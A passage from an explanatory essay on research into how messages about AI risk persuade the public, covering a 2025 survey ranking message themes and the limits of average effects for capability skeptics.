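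In that study, the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority also rose, from 93% to 96%, but agreement was so high at the start that there was almost no room to measure persuasion. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed a more typical audience, asking 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition. They tested 18 messages on six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

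Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so some people who are unmoved by warnings about extinction may respond to warnings about misuse. But this method only ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure how many people each would persuade. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

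None of these studies isolates capability skeptics, so their averages may not reflect how skeptics respond. If 30% of the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments doubted that AI works, an average rise of 0.25 points could mean that everyone's rating rose by 0.25, or that the skeptics' ratings stayed the same and everyone else's rose by about 0.36.

To find out how each approach affects skeptics, researchers would have to first ask people what they think AI can do, then randomly assign them to the different approaches, and afterward ask separately about capability, worry and policy. A message that concedes a skeptic's doubts about capability might make the skeptic more willing to support testing and also more certain that AI is weak. Measuring only worry would miss both effects.
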